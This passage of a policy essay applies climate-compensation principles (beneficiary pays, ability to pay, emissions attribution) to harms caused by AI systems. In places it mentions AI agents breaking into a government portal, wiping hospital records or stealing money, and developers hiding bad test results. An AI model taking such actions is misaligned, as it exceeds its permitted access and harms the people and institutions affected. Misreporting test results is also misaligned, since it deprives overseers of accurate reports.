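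The argument that those who profited should pay applies better to AI when the profit came from wrongdoing. In *Climate Change as Unjust Enrichment*, Gilboa, Kaplan and Sarel (2024) propose that courts use the law of enrichment against a narrow set of defendants. As Page reports, they count three kinds of climate profit as wrongful: gains from breaking an explicit environmental rule, from gross carelessness, and from corrupt conduct such as falsifying environmental records. An AI developer could similarly profit by breaking a law on testing, by running an agent without its usual safeguards, or by hiding bad test results. Courts could take only the extra profit from such conduct, so a careful developer could keep everything it earned.

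### Benefits that nobody asked for

The philosopher Robert Fullinwider rejected the principle with an example that Butt discusses. While you are on vacation, your neighbor pays a company to repave his driveway. An enemy of your neighbor swaps the instructions, so the workers pave yours instead, and the enemy cannot be found. Fullinwider thinks that paying your neighbor would be generous but that you have no duty to, because you never asked for a new driveway.

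Butt replies that Fullinwider makes the choice all or nothing. Suppose the work cost £500, and you would gladly have paid £200 for it but not £500. Charging you £500 would make you a victim too. If you pay £200, you are no worse off than if the enemy had never interfered, and your neighbor recovers part of his loss. Butt therefore limits the duty to what the gain is worth to the beneficiary.

A benefit that is part of your whole life, such as a childhood in a town with good hospitals, is harder to hand over. Mintz-Woo cites García-Portela's argument that giving up such benefits could be unreasonably demanding, and that people who keep them have not really chosen to. Butt also admits that courts would struggle to value benefits other than money, because anybody could claim to have preferred what they had before. He thinks the gains of companies and whole peoples are easier to assess, since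 one can look at their material position.

This objection does little to protect AI investors, because they chose to invest and their gains are in money. It does protect a patient whose tumor an AI system found during a routine scan, because she did not choose the system and nobody could reasonably ask her to give up the benefit.

### A limit that may leave most of the damage unpaid

Butt's limit makes the beneficiary-pays principle fairer to beneficiaries but less useful to victims. Suppose a developer saves $10 million by skipping tests, and the resulting accident does $200 million of damage. Under the polluter-pays principle, the developer owes $200 million. Under the beneficiary-pays principle, its shareholders owe at most the $10 million they gained. If an AI agent wipes a hospital's records, there may be no gain to give up, and no company's profits could cover the damage from a global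 catastrophe.

The gain can also exceed the damage. Page treats profiting from a wrong as an injustice separate from the harm, so he would recover the whole profit and have other schemes pay for climate damage. Under this approach, a developer that made $10 million from an unsafe model that hurt nobody might still have to give up the money. Taking the profit makes sense as a deterrent, but it does not compensate anyone for a loss.

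### When is a beneficiary involved in the harm?

According to Duus-Otterström (2017), many philosophers and political theorists accept some form of the beneficiary-pays principle. Huseby (2015) argues that the principle is implausible, and not only for climate change. *The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice* (2014) takes a position in between, arguing that innocent beneficiaries have a strong duty to give up their gains only if certain other conditions hold.

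In *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, Barry and Wiens show why benefiting from a wrong does not seem enough, by itself, to create a duty to its victims. If Bill steals John's car, gives it to Susan and disappears, Susan must return it although she is innocent. But suppose instead that a terrorist's bomb drives Bill into a café, where he meets Susan, and the two build a very profitable business. They would never have met without the bomb, yet they have no special duty to its victims.

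Barry and Wiens explain the difference by whether keeping the gain prolongs the harm. Susan prolongs John's loss by keeping the car, whereas the business partners do not prolong anybody's injuries by keeping their gain. A beneficiary can also prolong a wrong without holding a particular thing that belongs to the victim. In a law firm that systematically disadvantages women, perhaps no woman can show that she would have received a given promotion, but the men who were promoted still keep an advantage that came from violating the women's claim to fair treatment.

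This test seems right, and it excludes many people who gain from AI's dangers. A security company may sell more software after every AI break-in, but like the business partners, it is not keeping anything from the victims. Someone whose bank account receives money that an AI agent stole is in Susan's position and must return it. Shareholders whose dividends came from money saved by skipping safety tests are more like the promoted men. They owe something if people abroad had a just claim to have the developer carry out those tests, which is easier to argue where governments have agreed on what tests to require.

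Even if those who profited have a duty to pay, their profits may be hard to trace. Mintz-Woo points out that fossil fuel profits went to shareholders, managers and janitors, who spent them in shops, whose owners spent them again. Page wrote in 2012 that all existing wealth is tainted to some extent by the activities that cause climate change. J. Spencer Atkins, another defender of the beneficiary-pays principle, would treat everyone in industrialized countries as a beneficiary. But those people are also direct or indirect polluters, so the principle would add little to polluter pays. AI profits are newer and easier to trace, although pension funds and index funds are already spreading them among people who may not know they own shares in an AI company.

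### Polluter pays, then receives

A company that builds sea walls earns more as the sea rises. If everyone who gains from climate change had to give up the gain, nobody could profit from building sea walls, and companies would build fewer. Mintz-Woo and the economist Justin Leroux designed their alternative, "polluter pays, then receives", to avoid this problem.

They start from the fact that each ton of carbon dioxide affects many people. Most lose, but a few gain, at least for a while and under moderate warming. Swedish hotels may attract tourists who now find Italy too hot, and vineyards in Oregon may produce better wine. The polluter should pay each loser in proportion to the harm. Once it has paid them, it may receive payments from some of the winners in proportion to their windfall.

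Only passive winners have to pay, such as a grower whose grapes improve because the weather is warmer, since they did nothing to earn the gain. An active winner, such as a farmer who moves to new land or a company that starts making sea walls, keeps the profit. Mintz-Woo defends this distinction because active winners deserve their gains and because the world needs them to respond to climate change. He accepts that the distinction may be hard to measure in practice.

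In AI, the firms that sell defenses against rogue agents are active winners and should keep their profits for the same reason. The principle does not treat the activity itself as wrong, so it also suits an industry whose work is mostly lawful and often useful. Mintz-Woo gives the example of an innovator who increases the supply of medical experts by finding a better way to train people. Society might have reason to pay the innovator extra for this benefit, even if the innovation had already made a lot of money.

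AI developers would like the second half of the principle, but it would probably bring them less than they might expect. Mintz-Woo is concerned only with effects that prices leave out. When a hospital buys an AI service, its payment already rewards the developer. Someone who never uses AI might escape an infection because an AI-designed drug has made the disease rarer. She is closer to a passive winner, but it would be very hard to work out what she owes and to whom. A developer also cannot ask for a reward until it has compensated the people it harmed.

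### Who has gained by late 2026?

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). If "benefit" means realized profit, OpenAI has not benefited and would owe nothing.

Much of an AI developer's spending goes to the companies that supply its computing power. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, reported a net profit of about $73 billion for the year to January 2025. Basing payments on realized profit would therefore shift the bill from developers to their suppliers. But Page allows a defense for contractors who charged an oil company the market rate, because they gave fair value for what they received. If chip makers can use the same defense, neither company would pay, since the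 developer made no profit and the supplier earned its profit fairly. Page's windfall tax might still apply to the supplier if a government decided that its prices reflected a shortage of chips more than the value of its work.

Charging for realized profit would also harm safety. A developer could reduce its bill by spending its income on training the next, more dangerous model, so the companies racing hardest might owe the least.

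Share value gives a very different answer. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. The shares closed 17% higher that day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Within a week they had fallen below $83 (Fortune, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, 2026), but by December 4 they were about 45% above it (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, 2026). In little more than two weeks, the company's implied value had been both below $1.5 trillion and close to $2.2 trillion.

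Under this measure, a 1% levy on the lower value would raise nearly $15 billion from Anthropic's owners, about 18 times what governments have pledged to the loss-and-damage Fund. But a share price reflects investors' guesses about future profits, and an investor who has not sold may never receive the money. Owners' gains also differ. An early employee may have become very rich, while someone who bought on the first day and sold a week later lost money. A levy could instead apply to owners' profits when they sell their shares, which would exempt those who sold at a loss but postpone much of the payment for years.

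Users may have gained more than either group. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. If a student in Malawi would have paid $10 for coursework help and got it for $1, she gained $9, which doesn't appear in any company's accounts.

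If users' gains counted, the student would owe compensation too. This seems wrong, and the test Barry and Wiens propose explains why. Keeping what she learned does not prolong anyone's loss. The $1 she paid may not have covered the risks of the service, but the simplest remedy is to charge the developer for the harm it does and let its prices rise.

Host states also gain tax revenue. The United States can tax chip makers' profits and AI researchers' salaries even while the researchers' employer is losing money. Any part of that revenue that depends on weak safety rules is a gain from the state's own failure to regulate, so it strengthens a claim that people abroad might already have. The rest is ordinary tax revenue, and the beneficiary-pays principle gives outsiders no particular right to it.

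### Should a country's gains reduce its compensation?

Suppose AI saves a country $500 million a year through better medical diagnosis and teaching but costs it $100 million a year through fraud. Its government asks AI developers to pay the $100 million. They reply that the country is $400 million better off and should get nothing. Posner and Weisbach made a similar argument about the United States, a high emitter.

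This argument has some merit. If compensation is meant to leave people no worse off, it is odd to count only their losses. Developers that had to pay for every harm and got no credit for any benefit might also withhold useful services from poor countries. Courts sometimes subtract benefits from damages too. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a benefit can reduce damages if it came from the same wrongful conduct and served the same interest that the conduct harmed. If someone wrongfully digs up your field and improves its drainage, they may owe you less for the damage to the land, but the better drainage doesn't reduce what they owe for your distress.

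By that standard, most of the $500 million would not count. The country has presumably paid for what it used, as Shue argued about earlier medicines and technology, and a baker who breaks your window cannot subtract the value of the bread he sold you last week. The benefits also did not come from the fraud. Butt compares the victim's position with what it would have been without the injustice. Without the fraud, the country would still have had its diagnostic tools and would have been $500 million better off instead of $400 million, so the fraud cost it $100 million. On climate change, Page adds that the gains from emissions are too uneven to say that everybody benefited equally at everybody else's expense.

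The argument for subtracting benefits is stronger when the danger and the benefit are inseparable. If the same abilities that let a model design medicines also let it help someone design a biological weapon, avoiding the risk may mean giving up the medicines. If exposure to such a risk creates a debt, which "Can compensation be owed for a risk before harm occurs?" examines, the amount owed after subtracting benefits still depends on whose gains count.

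Suppose each person in a country of 10 million bears a risk that would warrant $3 in compensation. One million of them use AI, and each gains $20 from it beyond what they pay.

| Method | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Ignore the gains | $30 million |
| Subtract gains person by person | $27 million |
| Subtract gains for the country as a whole | $10 million |

If gains are deducted person by person, the users receive nothing because they have already gained more than $3, and the other nine million people receive $3 each. If gains are deducted for the country as a whole, the users' $20 million comes off the total, which leaves about $1 per person. The nine million who gained nothing from AI then lose most of their compensation because a minority gained a lot. Those nine million are likely to be the people without electricity, a good internet connection or a widely used language.

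Subtracting the national total would do less harm if the government taxed the users and passed the money on to everyone else. But developers cannot make governments do this, and many governments would not. It is fairer to subtract a benefit only from the compensation of the person who received it, and only if the benefit came from the same activity as the risk and that person did not already pay for it.

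## Should those most able to pay bear the cost?

The ability-to-pay principle assigns the costs of a harm to those with the most resources, so somebody pays even when the polluter is dead, bankrupt or impossible to find. But the principle gives victims no better claim than anyone else in need, and it would make rich countries such as Australia pay for AI accidents they had no part in. It works best for costs that nobody can collect from those responsible.

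### Why charge people who did nothing wrong?

Shue holds that when several parties must all contribute to a shared task, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. He explains the principle's appeal by showing the problem with a flat rate. Suppose three people earn $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year, and each must give up a third. The poorest gives the least, $300, but she is left with $600, and nobody can survive on less than $750 where she lives. The others still have $6,000 and $2,000. Shue therefore wants the rate to rise with wealth. His argument doesn't depend on how the three got their money, so it holds even if the richest earned every dollar fairly.

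*Climate change and the duties of the advantaged* (Caney, 2010) gives the main argument for making those most able to pay bear the cost of climate damage. Caney argues that the rich should pay even if the damage is not their fault, because some innocent people will bear the cost whatever happens. If neither the rich nor the poor pay, the victims bear it themselves, in flooded houses and lost crops. The rich have the least cause for complaint, because they can pay without giving up anything important. Similarly, if the person next to you at a table suddenly falls seriously ill, you ought to help even though you did not cause the illness.

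The ability-to-pay principle is also easier to apply. Caney cites an estimate that the sea in Bangladesh will rise by almost two meters by 2100, of which human-caused climate change accounts for only 70 centimeters. To apply the polluter-pays principle, someone has to work out how much damage those 70 centimeters would do by themselves. The ability-to-pay principle requires knowing only what protection Bangladesh needs and who can afford it. People there also need protection from the rest of the rise, for which there is no polluter to charge.

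AI could leave similar gaps. An agent might shut down a hospital's computers without leaving any trace of who was running it, or the developer might be known but bankrupt. Under the polluter-pays principle, whoever was responsible ought to pay, but in either case the hospital would get nothing.

However, Shue's version assumes that everyone already has a duty to contribute. Mintz-Woo reports the objection that being able to pay for something does not, by itself, mean that you ought to. Even if rich countries have a general duty to help, that duty might be to address the worst problems, or those that money can most easily solve, and these may have nothing to do with climate change. The same objection applies to AI, since a hospital that never had computers needs them as much as one that lost them to an AI agent.

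### Does it let polluters off?

Under the strictest version of the ability-to-pay principle, a rich country that emitted a great deal pays no more than an equally rich country that emitted little. Caney accepts that this ignores something important, and would charge more to people whose wealth came about unjustly. He compares two equally rich people, one who owes her fortune to excessive emissions and one who acquired hers fairly. Both can argue that taxing them would slow economic growth and restrict their freedom, but the second has a stronger case for keeping her money because she can also point to how she acquired it. Caney first applied the higher charge only to wealth from damaging the climate, then extended it to all unjust wealth, since a fortune inherited from slave traders is no easier to defend.

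He does not say how much more the owners of unjust wealth should pay. His revision also requires somebody to find out where the money came from, which is some of the work that the ability-to-pay principle was supposed to avoid.

In a thesis on sharing the costs of climate change, McLaughlin argues that ability to pay can also serve as a proxy for historical responsibility. This is reasonable for climate change, because most rich countries got rich by burning fossil fuels, but it fails for AI, because most rich countries have no leading AI developer.

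### Incentives and prudence

One objection is that people may put less effort into getting rich if they have to contribute more as they get richer. Shue answers that an arrangement can be fair without maximizing incentives, that more production is not always desirable, and that people need some incentive to produce but not an unlimited one. He accepts that the objection is a reason to set the rate cautiously. For loss and damage, the rates under discussion are tiny. Aggarwal and Manimaran (2025), in *How to Equitably Scale Up Finance for the Loss and Damage Fund*, propose that developed countries contribute at least 0.08% of their national output each year, or 80 cents of every $1,000. This would raise about $60 billion a year, over 70 times everything governments have pledged so far. It is hard to believe that anyone would work less because of a contribution this small.

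The effect on developers' incentives to be careful is more worrying. If rich governments pay for whatever damage AI does, a developer that skips safety tests saves money while others pay for the harm. Shue's replies don't address this problem. Caney partly addresses it by also giving the most advantaged a duty to build institutions that discourage future rule-breaking. Governments that pay for an AI accident should at least be able to recover the money from the developer, because otherwise their payments would subsidize carelessness.

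Mintz-Woo's worry about taking profits from companies that build sea walls applies here too. A heavy charge on a company that got rich by developing renewable energy would discourage work the world needs.

Asking those most able to pay to bear the cost may also seem unfair to prudent countries. Caney describes an example from the philosopher John Rawls, in which one society industrializes while another chooses a more pastoral way of life and ends up poorer. Rawls thinks justice does not require the richer society to help the poorer one. But his example differs from climate damage, because people in Vanuatu did not choose sea-level rise the way the pastoral society chose its way of life.

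A prudent country has a better complaint against another rich country that was less careful. If two countries earn the same from oil but only one saves the money, measuring ability to pay by savings makes the saver pay more because it was prudent. Basing contributions on national income would remove most of this unfairness. Moellendorf (2020), writing about who should cut emissions, would instead judge a state's capacity by its level of human development. An oil exporter with high incomes but poor schools would then count as less able than its income suggests.

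### A debt or aid?

If a country pays because it is rich, its payment looks less like a debt and more like foreign aid. Some people would welcome this. UNU-WIDER's *Climate Finance*, a blog post from a United Nations research institute, argues that countries' duties should depend on their capabilities, regardless of who is to blame for climate change. One of its reasons is that treating climate money as compensation has led governments to create many separate funds, even though climate and development problems overlap.

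Another reason is that nobody can say how large the debt is. Calculating it would require comparing today's world with one in which the rich countries had limited their emissions from some past date. If they had given up fossil fuels at the start of the industrial era, industrialization might have come much later or not at all, and poor countries might also be poorer today. UNU-WIDER prefers another argument from Rawls. People who did not know which country they would live in would probably want an international system that protected the most vulnerable, such as the inhabitants of low-lying islands.

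Poor countries would lose something if the payments were treated as aid instead of compensation owed. A government that owes $100 million for flood damage cannot settle the debt by building a road it had already promised. If the $100 million is aid, the government can take it from its existing aid budget by cutting a vaccination program.

Still, payments based on ability to pay can be an obligation rather than charity. Income tax is based on what people can afford, and it is compulsory. If the loss-and-damage Fund had a binding formula based on national income, poor countries could count on the money, although paying would not mean admitting that anyone had wronged them.

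### Common but differentiated responsibilities

The 1992 climate convention bases governments' duties on both their contribution to climate change and their ability to address it. Under Article 3, in UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, they are to protect the climate "in accordance with their common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Every state has duties, but developed countries should take the lead.

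The Rio Declaration of the same year gives the reasons more explicitly. In it, as Caney points out, developed countries acknowledged a particular responsibility because of both the pressure their societies put on the environment and the technology and money they command. Neither document contains a formula for weighing the two, so a government could sign even if it thought only its wealth obliged it to do more. The International Court of Justice has since used the principle only as a guide to how much to expect of each state.

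*Common but Different Futures* (Ray, 2021) traces how governments have applied the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". They built it into the 1997 Kyoto Protocol's rules on cutting emissions but, because wealthier countries objected, did not tie it explicitly to historical emissions. At Copenhagen in 2009, they separated the least developed countries and small island states from other developing countries. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country draws up its own plan in light of its "national circumstances".

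In a report on fairness in the climate talks, the Pew Center on Global Climate Change (1998) tried to make the principle more precise by suggesting three criteria for dividing duties among countries: responsibility for emissions, standard of living, and opportunity to reduce emissions. The third criterion is of little use in deciding who should pay for a flood that has already happened. For AI, it would be a strong reason to put most of the duty to prevent harm on developers and host states, since they can make the models safer and rich outsiders mostly cannot.

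Ray also wants developing countries to explore the principle for AI, but only for the climate costs of developing and running it. Extending it to dangerous models would be a much bigger step. Rich host states might, for example, ask poor countries to report AI incidents or to keep unlicensed developers out of their data centers. Shue has an argument that would help poor countries bargain. If you are starving and a neighbor asks you to stop looking for food and help mend his roof, you can reasonably ask for food in return. A poor government could likewise ask for help with its own urgent problems before spending scarce money on AI safety.

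### China, the Gulf states and a list from 1992

The climate convention lists the countries that must provide money to developing ones, essentially the members of the OECD in 1992. At the time, these countries had emitted the most and could best afford to pay, so either reason justified choosing them. The list leaves out several countries that have since become rich, high-emitting or both.

Aggarwal and Manimaran scored countries on 11 indicators of responsibility, capability and vulnerability to climate change, and sorted them into five groups. Most of the 25 countries in their "most responsible" group are old industrial powers, but the group also includes South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, which count as developing countries under the climate treaties.

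| | Income per person | Emissions per person |
|---|---|---|
| Average for developed countries | $47,392 | 9.5 tons |
| South Korea | $49,600 | no figure |
| United Arab Emirates | $69,100 | 25.5 tons |

The United States emits 17.7 tons per person, considerably less than the Emirates.

Aggarwal and Manimaran put China and Saudi Arabia in a second group, countries with "emerging responsibility" that became large emitters only in recent decades. They would ask this group for technology, risk assessments and targeted aid, and would apply the 0.08% minimum only to developed countries.

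China is the hardest case because its responsibility depends on how emissions are counted. According to Caney, China emitted more carbon dioxide than the United States in 2006 (6,220 million tons versus 5,801 million), but far less per person (4.7 tons versus 19.3). The per-person gap has narrowed considerably since then. The starting date also matters. If only emissions since 1990 count, Britain is not responsible for the coal it burned in the 19th century, while China is still responsible for most of what it has ever emitted.

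Established donors can argue that they should not pay more while other countries are left off the donor list. China and the Gulf states can reply that they should not have to pay until those donors have met their own obligations. A formula would settle who should pay, but governments would still have to agree on it.

A list of AI host states would go out of date even faster. One drawn up in December 2026 would have the United States and China at the top, but a country with cheap electricity and enough chips might join them within a few years. Recalculating each country's share every year would avoid this.

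### Polluters first, then the wealthy

Caney combines the two principles in a fixed order. In the 2010 version, people first pay for the climate change they have caused, unless this would push them below a decent standard of living. The wealthy then cover the rest, and those whose wealth came about unjustly pay more of it. The rest includes damage from the emissions of earlier generations, from the emissions poor people need, and from natural changes in the climate. In an earlier version, the wealthy also covered emissions by people who could not have known the danger and by polluters whom nobody can make pay.

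Caney considers his proposal one way of interpreting common but differentiated responsibilities, though it differs from the usual interpretation. The duties he proposes apply to individuals and companies as well as states. And if people today pay for damage from the emissions of earlier generations of their country, they do so because they are rich, not because their country produced those emissions.

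Knight (2011), in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, agrees with combining several principles but objects to how Caney treats polluters. People in very cold countries have to burn fuel to keep warm, and Knight thinks it unfair to charge them as much per ton as people who like powerful cars. He also thinks the exemption for the poor gives them a license to pollute. A poor man who could heat his home with clean energy has no reason to choose it over slightly cheaper coal if someone else will pay for the damage. If the exemption stops at a particular income, someone just below the line pays nothing while someone just above it pays in full.

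Caney responded in *Justice and the duties of the advantaged* (2011) that Knight had largely misinterpreted him. Caney had already written that poor people should avoid high emissions if they can develop in other ways without great sacrifice. This answers the most serious part of the coal example but leaves the sharp line in place, which a charge that rises gradually with income would soften.

For AI, the wealthy would be left with the costs of harm caused by untraceable agents, bankrupt developers, and unforeseeable failures. These costs would be smaller than in the climate case, where people long dead caused much of the damage. But a single large disaster could raise them quickly by bankrupting the company that caused it.

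### Rich countries without an AI developer

Suppose an AI agent of unknown origin erases a poor country's land registry, and thousands of families can no longer prove that they own their homes. Caney's argument suggests that Norway should help pay to rebuild the registry, since innocent people will bear the cost either way and Norwegians can do so more easily than the families.

Some philosophers hold that people have a duty to help their compatriots but only a duty not to harm foreigners. Shue doubts that borders matter so much, and adds that the objection is especially weak when rich states that caused the environmental problem raise it. That second reply does not work against Norway, which did not build the agent. Anyone who wants Norway to pay has to defend a duty to help foreigners, which many voters would reject. The argument is easier to make if Norwegian companies or pension funds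 have gained from unsafe AI, but then it rests partly on Norway having benefited, not only on its ability to pay.

Rich outsiders are also potential victims. OpenAI's agent broke into an Australian government portal, and it would be strange to answer Australia's complaint by charging it for AI accidents elsewhere. An AI fund that charged rich outsiders would have to let them claim for their own losses, or at least reduce their contributions accordingly.

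On balance, rich countries without AI developers should contribute, but only after developers and their host states have paid as much as can be collected from them. These contributing countries should also get a say in safety rules, since otherwise they would be paying for losses they can do nothing to prevent.

### Does a rich developer owe more than a poor one?

Two companies each release an AI agent that does $50 million of damage. One company is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the other is a start-up with $20 million in the bank. Under the polluter-pays principle, they owe the same amount, just as a thief has to return a stolen computer whether he is rich or poor. Under the ability-to-pay principle, the large company should pay nearly all of the $100 million, even though its competitor's agent did half the damage.

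Caney's rule supports charging each company $50 million. He excuses polluters to protect people from poverty, and a company has no standard of living to protect. The start-up's owners may lose their investment and its staff may have to find other jobs, but few will go hungry. The start-up should therefore pay its $20 million even if this ruins it, and the remaining $30 million falls to those who can afford it, perhaps including the large company.

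Knight's worry about a license to pollute is another reason not to excuse small developers. If they paid less, a large developer could move its riskiest work into a subsidiary with hardly any money. An exemption makes more sense for a clinic in a poor country that installed a faulty medical chatbot, because a large bill might close the clinic and leave its patients without a doctor.

A rich developer owes its victims no more than a poor one does for the same harm. But a rich developer can afford better tests, so it has less excuse for not running them.

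A developer that is losing money might offer to pay later, once AI has made it, or the whole world, much richer. Caney rejects a similar proposal to leave climate change to richer future generations, because preventing the damage now costs less than dealing with it later, and because it is wrong to knowingly let people come to harm on the understanding that someone will compensate them afterwards. Paying later also would not help a hospital that needs new computers this month.

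### A $10 billion loss and three countries

In a hypothetical case, a flaw in an AI system shuts down a poor country's banks and electricity grid for several weeks, costing $10 billion. The developer that trained the system is based in country A, and the company that adapted and sold it is based in country B. Country C is rich and has no AI developer, but its businesses use AI and its pension funds own shares in A's developer. For simplicity, each country is responsible for its own companies and can collect the money from them.

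Suppose everyone agrees on the three countries' shares of contribution, benefit and ability. The section "Can a developer's share of AI harm be measured like a share of emissions?" discusses whether anyone could know the shares of contribution.

| Basis for the bill | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 70%: $7 billion | 30%: $3 billion | 0%: nothing |
| Benefit | 50%: $5 billion | 20%: $2 billion | 30%: $3 billion |
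| Ability | 40%: $4 billion | 25%: $2.5 billion | 35%: $3.5 billion |
| Equal mix of contribution and ability | 55%: $5.5 billion | 27.5%: $2.75 billion | 17.5%: $1.75 billion |

C's bill varies most across the principles, from nothing to $3.5 billion. A's ranges from $4 billion to $7 billion, and B's from $2 billion to $3 billion. A and B pay something under every principle, so they can argue only about the amount, while C can argue that it owes nothing. In negotiations, A would probably favor ability to pay and C would favor contribution. The poor country receives $10 billion in every case, so it has reason to support whichever principle the others will follow.

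The equal mix averages each country's shares of contribution and ability, much like the formula that small island states proposed for their insurance pool in 1991. The equal weights are arbitrary, and changing them can greatly change what a country owes. If contribution counted three times as much as ability, C would owe $875 million instead of $1.75 billion. Under the equal mix, C also has to pay even though A and B could pay for everything. A pays $1.5 billion less than its share of the damage, and most of C's payment covers the difference.

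Under Caney's rule, C pays nothing as long as A and B pay for what they caused. But suppose A's developer goes bankrupt and A's parliament refuses to provide public money, so A pays only $4 billion of its $7 billion. Those who can afford it must cover the remaining $3 billion. Caney gives no formula for dividing it, but B and C could split it in proportion to their ability to pay, a ratio of 25 to 35. B would pay another $1.25 billion, bringing its total to $4.25 billion, and C would pay $1.75 billion.

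B now pays more than A, although it contributed less than half as much to the damage. B can fairly object that it has already paid its own share. Caney accepts that it is unfair to make people make up for those who break the rules. But he thinks that charging the poor or leaving the victims without help would be worse, and that those who pay extra should take their complaint to the rule-breakers. B and C should therefore have a legal right to recover the $3 billion from A once it is able or willing to pay. Without that right, A would save $3 billion by refusing, and other host states would have a reason to do the same.

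## Can a developer's share of AI harm be measured like a share of emissions?

Scientists can now estimate how much economic damage one oil company's emissions have done through extreme heat, although the true figure could be about half or twice the estimate. Nobody can do the same for an AI developer, because AI has no equivalent of the ton of carbon dioxide, which does the same damage whoever emits it. A single AI incident can be easier to trace than a flood because investigators may be able to use a log to identify exactly which system caused it, but the developer usually holds that log.

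### Counting the tons

Attribution means estimating how much of a harm is due to a given cause or actor. For climate damage, researchers count the greenhouse gas an emitter produced, model how much warming it added, estimate how that warming changed an extreme event such as a heatwave, and then put a price on the extra damage.

For the first step, Heede (2013), in *Tracing anthropogenic carbon dioxide and methane emissions*, searched annual reports, regulatory filings and company histories going back to 1854. He covered 90 large producers of fossil fuels and cement: 50 investor-owned companies, 31 state-owned ones, and 9 current or former centrally planned states. For each fuel, his calculation was roughly:

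*Emissions = fuel produced × carbon content × share burned + gas flared, vented or leaked during production*

Carbon content matters most for coal. Ten million tons of anthracite, which is about 72% carbon, produce some 26 million tons of carbon dioxide, while the same weight of lignite produces about 12 million. The share burned is slightly below 100% because about 8% of oil ends up in products such as road surfaces and lubricants.

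Heede found that 90 producers accounted for 914 billion tons of emissions, or 63% of the world's industrial carbon dioxide and methane from 1751 to 2010. The Carbon Majors database, which continues this work, covers 180 producers that account for 69% of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement since 1750.

Many early records are missing, and coal companies often do not report whether a mine is underground, even though underground mines leak far more methane. When one company had bought another, Heede assigned the earlier emissions to the surviving company, which is a judgment about responsibility rather than a measurement. Still, his totals for oil, gas and coal for 1980–2010 came within 3.3% of those derived from an independent database.

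### What Chevron's emissions cost

In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Nature, 2025), Callahan and Mankin carried out the other three steps for 111 producers. They ran a simple climate model more than 1,000 times with all the world's emissions, and then again without one company's carbon dioxide and methane. The difference is the warming due to that company. Chevron accounted for about 0.025°C of the slightly more than 1°C of warming by 2020.

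They then used 80 simulations from larger climate models to convert global warming into local heat, measured as the temperature of the five hottest days of the year. ExxonMobil's emissions made those days 0.036°C hotter on average between 1991 and 2020. They estimated the economic damage from the past relationship between hot days and economic growth. In tropical regions, each extra degree on the five hottest days reduces growth by more than one percentage point, while temperate regions lose much less. The calculation assumes that economies recover after two or three years, which lowers the estimated total damage.

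| Producer | Heat losses, 1991–2020 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | $2.05 trillion | $0.85–3.64 trillion |
| Gazprom | $2.00 trillion | $0.83–3.55 trillion |
| Chevron | $1.98 trillion | $0.79–3.57 trillion |
| ExxonMobil | $1.91 trillion | $0.77–3.43 trillion |
| BP | $1.45 trillion | $0.59–2.60 trillion |
| All 111 producers | $28 trillion | $12–49 trillion |

The uncertainty ranges are wide, but even the 99% ranges for the five largest producers exclude zero, so these producers almost certainly caused some damage. The evidence is less clear for single events. For the 2010 heatwave in Russia, the best estimate of the loss attributed to Chevron is $2.8 billion, but the 90% range runs from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion.

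The result also depends on when the counting starts. An emitter responsible for 5% of global emissions since 1850 caused $4.2 trillion in heat losses. The figure falls to $3.3 trillion if the count starts in 1977, when ExxonMobil first made a successful projection of global warming, and to $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990. Callahan and Mankin leave the choice of start date to courts and lawmakers. They also attribute emissions to producers when customers burned the fuel, and do not subtract the benefits of the energy. Someone who thinks drivers should pay for the harm from their own gasoline could accept the study's temperature estimates and still disagree that producers owe these amounts.

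### Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on October 28, 2025, as a Category 5 storm, the strongest category. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Assessment of the Effects and Impacts of Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica* counts 45 confirmed deaths and about 85,000 damaged or destroyed homes. It puts the cost at $12.2 billion: $7.6 billion in damage to buildings and other assets, $3.9 billion in lost production and services, and $0.7 billion in extra spending. The total equals 56.7% of Jamaica's 2024 national output, according to the Jamaica Observer (2026). Even the estimate of physical damage took months to settle. Three weeks after the storm, the World Bank (2025) had put it at $8.8 billion.

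How much of this was due to climate change? Imperial College London's *Climate Change Impact Attribution of Hurricane Melissa* gives two very different answers: 79% of the likelihood of such a storm, but only 12% of the damage. Both come from the same kind of formula:

*Share of likelihood = (chance now − chance before industrialization) ÷ chance now*

*Share of damage = (damage now − damage before industrialization) ÷ damage now*

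In Imperial's model, a storm this strong used to hit Jamaica about once in 8,100 years and now does so about once in 1,700 years, so the increase accounts for 79% of the current likelihood. To estimate the damage, the researchers simulated many storms along Melissa's track, both with today's winds and with the roughly 7% weaker winds of a cooler world. Those weaker winds would still have wrecked much of the same area. The 12% estimate for damage barely changed in tests where the total loss varied almost fivefold, but nobody has checked the damage formula against winds this extreme in Jamaica.

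Applying the two percentages to the $7.6 billion of physical damage gives $6.0 billion and $0.9 billion. The lower figure is the better basis for compensation, because in the model climate change affects the strength of storms but not their number. Without climate change, Jamaica would still have had a hurricane that day, but a somewhat weaker one.

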